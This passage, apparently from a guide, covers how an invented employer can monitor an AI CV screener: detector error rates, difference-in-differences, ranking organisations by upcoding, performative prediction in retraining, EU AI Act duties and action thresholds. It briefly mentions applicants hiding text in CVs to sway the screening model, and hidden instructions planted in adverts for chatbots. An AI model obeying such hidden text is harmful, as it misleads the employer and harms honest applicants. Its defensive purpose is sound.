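| Automatic ban, 1 percent game their CVs | 80 | 198 | 71 percent |
| Automatic ban, 20 percent game their CVs | 1,600 | 160 | 9 percent |
| Ban after a person checks, 1 percent game their CVs | 72 | 10 | 12 percent |

The detector is equally good in the first two rows, but most of the bans in the first row are wrong because so few applicants there game their CVs. The last row assumes that the person checking clears 95 percent of the honest applicants and confirms 90 percent of the guilty ones. At ten minutes each, checking all 278 flagged CVs would take about 46 hours a year.

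Even then, about one ban in eight is wrong. Cutting that to one in a hundred without human checks would require a detector that wrongly flags no more than about one honest applicant in 12,000.

The automatic system may still improve the employer's choice of whom to interview. On the earlier estimate, gaming would misallocate 30 interviews, and the detector would prevent 24 of those errors. It would also flag 198 honest applicants, but only 5 percent of applicants get an interview, so the group would lose about ten interviews in total this year. Setting aside a doubtful application may therefore be defensible, but the ban also shuts those 198 people out for another five years for something they didn't do.

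An employer may not need to punish applicants who hide text in their CVs. It can score each CV from an image of the page, so that the model never receives text a person couldn't see. Hidden text then gives the applicant no advantage, and nobody loses an interview because of a false alarm.

Padded experience is visible, so the employer has to check it another way, such as asking about it at the interview or contacting a former employer. A ban makes more sense for someone who has clearly invented a job, provided they first get a chance to explain.

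The employer could also copy ICML by hiding an instruction in its job advert to catch applicants who paste the advert into a chatbot. But using a chatbot to write a truthful CV does no obvious harm. A blind applicant's screen reader might also read the hidden instruction aloud, and the applicant might follow it in good faith.

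## Checking the forecast after launch

The employer's ratings are guesses about what people will do. After launch, the employer can count what people actually do, but it needs figures from before launch to compare with, and most of those are hard to reconstruct later.

### What to record before launch

| What to record | How the employer can get it |
|---|---|
| The proxy | Run the screener on last year's applications and note the average score and the 500th-best score |
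| An independent measure of the outcome | Ask interviewers who haven't seen the scores whether each person could do the job |
| Volume per person | Count applications per applicant, and near-identical CVs under different names |
| Complaints | Count them per 1,000 applicants and sort them by subject |

Last year's applicants wrote for human readers, so their scores show how the screener rates people who haven't adapted to it. Interviewers shouldn't see the scores, because they might be kinder to people with high ones. Performance after six months in the job would be a better measure, but it arrives late and covers only about 50 new staff a year.

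The employer should also give 20 of its 500 interviews to applicants picked at random from below the cut-off. Otherwise it will never find out whether the people it rejects could have done the job.

### When scores rise and results don't

The main warning sign is a proxy that improves while the outcome it stands for does not. For example, anaemia diagnoses tripled at some hospitals while transfusions rose far less. Podimata gives the example of a pupil who switches schools to get a better class rank without becoming a stronger student.

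| Average score | Share of interviewees who could do the job | Possible explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Up | Up | Applicants have improved, or stronger people are applying |
| Up | Same | Applicants are padding their CVs, or describing real experience better |
| Up | Down | Weak applicants are gaming their way past better ones |
| Same | Down | The job has become harder, or interviewers have become stricter |

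The employer has to check a sample of the claims to tell padding from better descriptions. It can also compare how well people with the same score do in different years. If 70 percent of interviewees who scored 80 to 85 could do the job last year and only 50 percent can this year, the score has become a worse guide, whether or not anyone lied.

Small changes from one year to the next are weak evidence of a real trend. If 500 people are interviewed each year and about 60 percent of them can do the job, the figure could differ by six points between two years by chance.

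### Comparing with places that don't use the system

Suppose codes for complex cases rise from 30 to 38 percent of stays at hospitals that adopt AI, and from 30 to 33 percent at hospitals that don't. The estimated effect of adoption is

(38 − 30) − (33 − 30) = 5 percentage points

Economists call this method difference-in-differences. Someone who looked only at the adopting hospitals would blame AI for all eight points.

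The answer is right only if complex codes would have changed by the same amount in both groups without AI. If the adopting hospitals had also hired more coding staff, and their complex codes would have risen by six points anyway, AI accounts for only two points. Earlier figures can partly check this. If complex codes rose two points more at those hospitals over an earlier period of the same length, and that gap would have continued, AI accounts for three points.

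The other hospitals may also copy the adopters' coding habits. AI would then have caused part of their three-point rise, and subtracting that rise would understate AI's total effect.

The same method could help with curl's uncertain recovery. Comparing curl with similar projects that kept paying for reports would help separate the effect of ending payments from that of better AI tools, which reporters on all the projects could use.

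An organisation with several sites can create its own comparison by staggering their start dates. Suppose a hospital group draws lots to decide which sites start in January, May and September. The table shows the percentage of stays with complex codes.

| Sites starting in | Before | January to April | May to August | September to December |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 30 | 36 | 37 | 38 |
| May | 30 | 31 | 37 | 38 |
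| September | 30 | 31 | 32 | 38 |

Each group of sites rises by six points when it starts using the system and by one point in every other period, so the system adds about five points. A new billing rule in May would have affected all the sites that month. From September, every site uses the system, so the only comparison left is with sites that started earlier, whose coding may still be changing.

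The employer could use the screener for a random half of its job adverts in the first year and have recruiters read the applications for the rest. Comparing the two halves should reveal errors quickly, but it may underestimate gaming, because applicants need time to learn what works and a CV-advice firm has less reason to study a screener that covers only half the jobs. The employer should therefore have recruiters keep reading the applications for some jobs after the first year. But if they do so for only one job in ten, the share of suitable interviewees would have to differ by about 14 percentage points between the two groups to stand out clearly from chance.

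### Ranking organisations by how much they game

An insurer or regulator may want to audit the organisations that game the most, but the one that reports the most illness may have the sickest patients. *Who's Gaming the System?* (Chang, Warrenburg and colleagues, 2024) proposes a method for cases where nobody knows the true rate of illness.

They assume that each organisation reports the rate d that gives the largest value of

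R(d) − λc(d − d*)

where R is the payment, d* is the true rate, c is the cost of exaggerating, and λ is how strongly that cost deters the organisation. A low λ means more gaming. In their example, the payment equals the reported rate and the cost is the square of the exaggeration, so each health plan exaggerates by 1/(2λ).

| | Plan A | Plan B |
|---|---|---|
| Deterrence (λ) | 10 | 30 |
| True rate | 5 percent | 12 percent |
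| Exaggeration | 5 points | 1.7 points |
| Reported rate | 10 percent | 13.7 percent |

An auditor who sees only the reported rates would investigate Plan B, which games less. Chang and colleagues prove that an auditor can't work out λ from the reported rate alone, because the true rate is unknown. But the auditor can still rank the plans by how much they game, by estimating what each would have reported for the same people. Plan B would have reported 6.7 percent for Plan A's members, and Plan A reported 10 percent, so Plan A games more.

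In practice, the method works like this:

1. Train a model to predict whether someone receives a diagnosis from their age, earlier health and health plan.
2. Change only the plan in the model's input, and record how the predicted rate changes.
3. Repeat this for every pair of plans, and sort the plans by the results.

The method requires data on everything that affects both which plan people are in and how ill they are. Each plan must also have some members who are similar to members of the other plans. The method treats any remaining difference between plans as gaming, so a plan whose doctors are better at finding real illness would appear to be gaming.

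Chang and colleagues simulated 20 organisations with quite different populations and looked for the five worst. With seven audits, their best method found 86 percent of them on average, compared with 52 percent for a method that looks for unusual records. Seven random audits would find 35 percent. When the populations were alike, their best method had no advantage. The simulated data also met all the method's assumptions, which real data may not.

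They then tried it on 37,893 people in Medicare. They ranked US states by how readily people there received a diabetes diagnosis, given their earlier health, and compared the ranking with 104 statistics about each state's health care. Four of the five strongest positive correlations were with measures of for-profit care, which earlier research had linked to upcoding. The strongest correlation was 0.29.

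This is weak support. Among 104 unrelated statistics, about five would pass the usual test of significance by chance, and only one of the five strongest positive correlations passed it. States also don't choose diagnosis codes, and differences in the quality of care could produce the same ranking. Chang and colleagues call the test exploratory and recommend running the method alongside existing audits, without acting on its results, before anyone adopts it.

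The employer could similarly rank the recruitment agencies that send it CVs, and check the CVs from the highest-ranked agencies first. It shouldn't drop an agency because of its rank, since an agency with better candidates could rank just as high.

### When a model retrains on its own effects

Providers often retrain a model on recent data, some of which the model may have helped to produce. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls a prediction performative when it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. For example, a bank may charge more interest to a borrower it expects to default, and the higher interest makes default more likely.

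Suppose the bank would lose an average of $50 per loan to some group if it charged them its lowest rate. For each dollar of loss it predicts, it raises their interest enough to add ε dollars to the actual loss. Each year it retrains the model on the latest losses. If θ is the current prediction, the next one is

θ(next) = 50 + εθ

| | ε = 0.2 | ε = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| First prediction | $50.00 | $50.00 |
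| After one retraining | $60.00 | $105.00 |
| After two | $62.00 | $165.50 |
| After three | $62.40 | $232.05 |
| Eventually | $62.50 | Keeps growing |

When ε is 0.2, the prediction settles at $62.50, because 50 + 0.2 × 62.50 = 62.50. When ε is 1.1, the prediction rises by a larger amount each time until the bank stops lending or has nothing more to lose.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining settles on a single stable model if

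ε < γ/β

Here ε is the most that the data can shift for each unit of change in the model. γ is the minimum curvature of the model's error, meaning how sharply the error must rise as the settings move away from the best ones. β is the most that the slope of the error can change for each unit of change in the data or the settings. The condition requires people to react weakly enough to the model, compared with how strongly the data determine its settings. For the squared error that statisticians often use, γ and β are equal, so ε must be below 1, as in the bank example.

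Each retraining multiplies the distance from the stable model by at most εβ/γ, according to a review by Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), *Performative Prediction*. In the bank example with ε at 0.2, the distance falls from $12.50 to $2.50 and then to $0.50.

When the condition fails, retraining may still settle, but *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, warns that this is not guaranteed. The predictions may instead swing back and forth. For example, if a traffic app predicts that a road will be clear, drivers fill it. The app then predicts a jam, drivers avoid the road, and it is clear again.

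Large neural networks generally don't meet the curvature condition, so the theorem guarantees nothing about a screener built on one. The employer's provider can instead measure how much the scores of a fixed set of old CVs change at each retraining. In the bank example, the changes shrink from $10 to $2 to $0.40 when ε is 0.2, and grow from $55 to $60.50 to $66.55 when it is 1.1. If the changes grow, the provider has reason to stop retraining and investigate, though a shift in the job market could also cause the growth.

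A stable result may not be a good one. If ε were 0.9, the bank's prediction would settle at $500, ten times the loss at the lowest interest rate. The prediction would be exactly right, so the bank would see no reason to change it. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare such a model to an echo chamber. They suggest testing for stability by training a new model on current data and checking whether it does better than the old one. The $500 prediction would pass this test, and the bank would discover the problem only by offering some of these borrowers a lower rate.

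The employer could get stuck in the same way. If the screener gives career changers low scores, nobody interviews them, and the next round of training data contains no career changers who did well. The 20 random interviews give the employer a chance to notice if those scores are wrong.

Even the model with the smallest error can be a bad choice. Perdomo and colleagues give the example of a coin whose bias depends on the forecast. Suppose it lands heads 70 percent of the time when the forecast is 50 percent, and this chance rises by one percentage point for every five points added to the forecast. Retraining settles on a forecast of 75 percent, which is correct. If the forecast were 83 percent, the coin would land heads only 77 percent of the time. Yet the average squared error would be slightly smaller (0.183 instead of 0.188), because a more lopsided coin is easier to predict. A company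 can similarly reduce its errors by making people more predictable, which Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call "steering", but this may not be good for those people.

### What EU law requires after sale

According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 72*, a European Commission page with the amended law, providers of high-risk systems must collect and analyse performance data throughout a system's life. They must also check that the system still meets the legal requirements and, where relevant, study how it interacts with other AI systems. For a screener, those might include the chatbots applicants use. The Commission must publish guidance and a template for the monitoring plan by 2 September 2027.

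The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 26* also requires the employer to monitor the screener according to the provider's instructions, tell applicants about it, and keep the automatic logs under the employer's control for at least six months. Six months of logs is not enough to compare one year's applicants with the next, so the employer should keep yearly totals for longer. If the employer has reason to think that the screener presents a risk even when staff follow the instructions, it must inform the provider and the authorities and suspend use.

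It must also report any serious incident to the provider immediately. The provider then has at most 15 days to report most incidents to the authorities, or 10 if someone has died (Future of Life Institute's *Article 73*). DLA Piper (2025) quotes a definition of "serious incident" that includes breaches of EU law protecting fundamental rights, so a manager's use of the screener to reject pregnant applicants would probably count. The final guidance on serious incidents was still unpublished when the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) appeared.

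The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the law that postponed the high-risk rules for hiring systems to December 2027. The law also exempts systems already on the market or in use by then, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. A private employer that launches a screener now might therefore never come under these rules. It isn't obvious whether yearly retraining would count as a significant change.

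### Rules for the invented employer

The employer should decide before launch which readings will make it act, while nobody has results to defend. The thresholds below are examples.

| Reading | Action |
|---|---|
| The detector finds 133 gamed CVs in a year | Rate hidden text again, and score CVs from page images |
| The average score rises by five points, but no more interviewees could do the job | Rate padding again, and check the claims of 100 interviewees |
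| More than 2 percent of applicants apply twice for one job under different details | Tighten the limit by confirming a phone number before scoring |
| A recruiter uses both permitted reruns on most of their jobs | Tighten the limit so that a colleague approves every rerun |
| Changes in old CVs' scores grow at two retrainings in a row | Stop retraining and return to the earlier version |
| Anyone uses the screener to discriminate unlawfully | Suspend it the same day, tell the provider and review past decisions |
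| In the first year, the share of suitable interviewees is nine points lower for screened jobs than for the others | Withdraw the screener |
| At least 12 of the 20 random interviewees could do the job, when 60 percent of the top scorers can | Withdraw the screener, because random choice seems to work as well |

The employer reaches its limit of ten misallocated interviews at about 167 gamed CVs, and 133 is 80 percent of that number. The nine-point gap allows for chance when each half of the jobs has 250 interviews. The test with 20 random interviewees is also fairly unlikely to give a misleading result by chance. If only 30 percent of rejected applicants could do the job, 12 or more of the 20 would be suitable about one time in 200.

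The employer should compare each result with a forecast that assumed the same safeguards. It should also record any effects that the planning group did not predict.

One year is too short to check forecasts of rare effects. If the team expects a manager to screen out pregnant applicants once in five years, the chance of at least one case in any given year is about 18 percent. Seeing one case or none in a year therefore wouldn't prove the rating right or wrong.

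Someone who doesn't run the screener should collect the figures, because its manager has a reason to keep them below the thresholds. The employer also needs enough recruiters who can still judge CVs without the screener. If managers have halved the team, withdrawing the screener would leave too few people to read 10,000 applications. Having recruiters handle applications for some jobs without the screener each year keeps them in practice and provides the comparison group.
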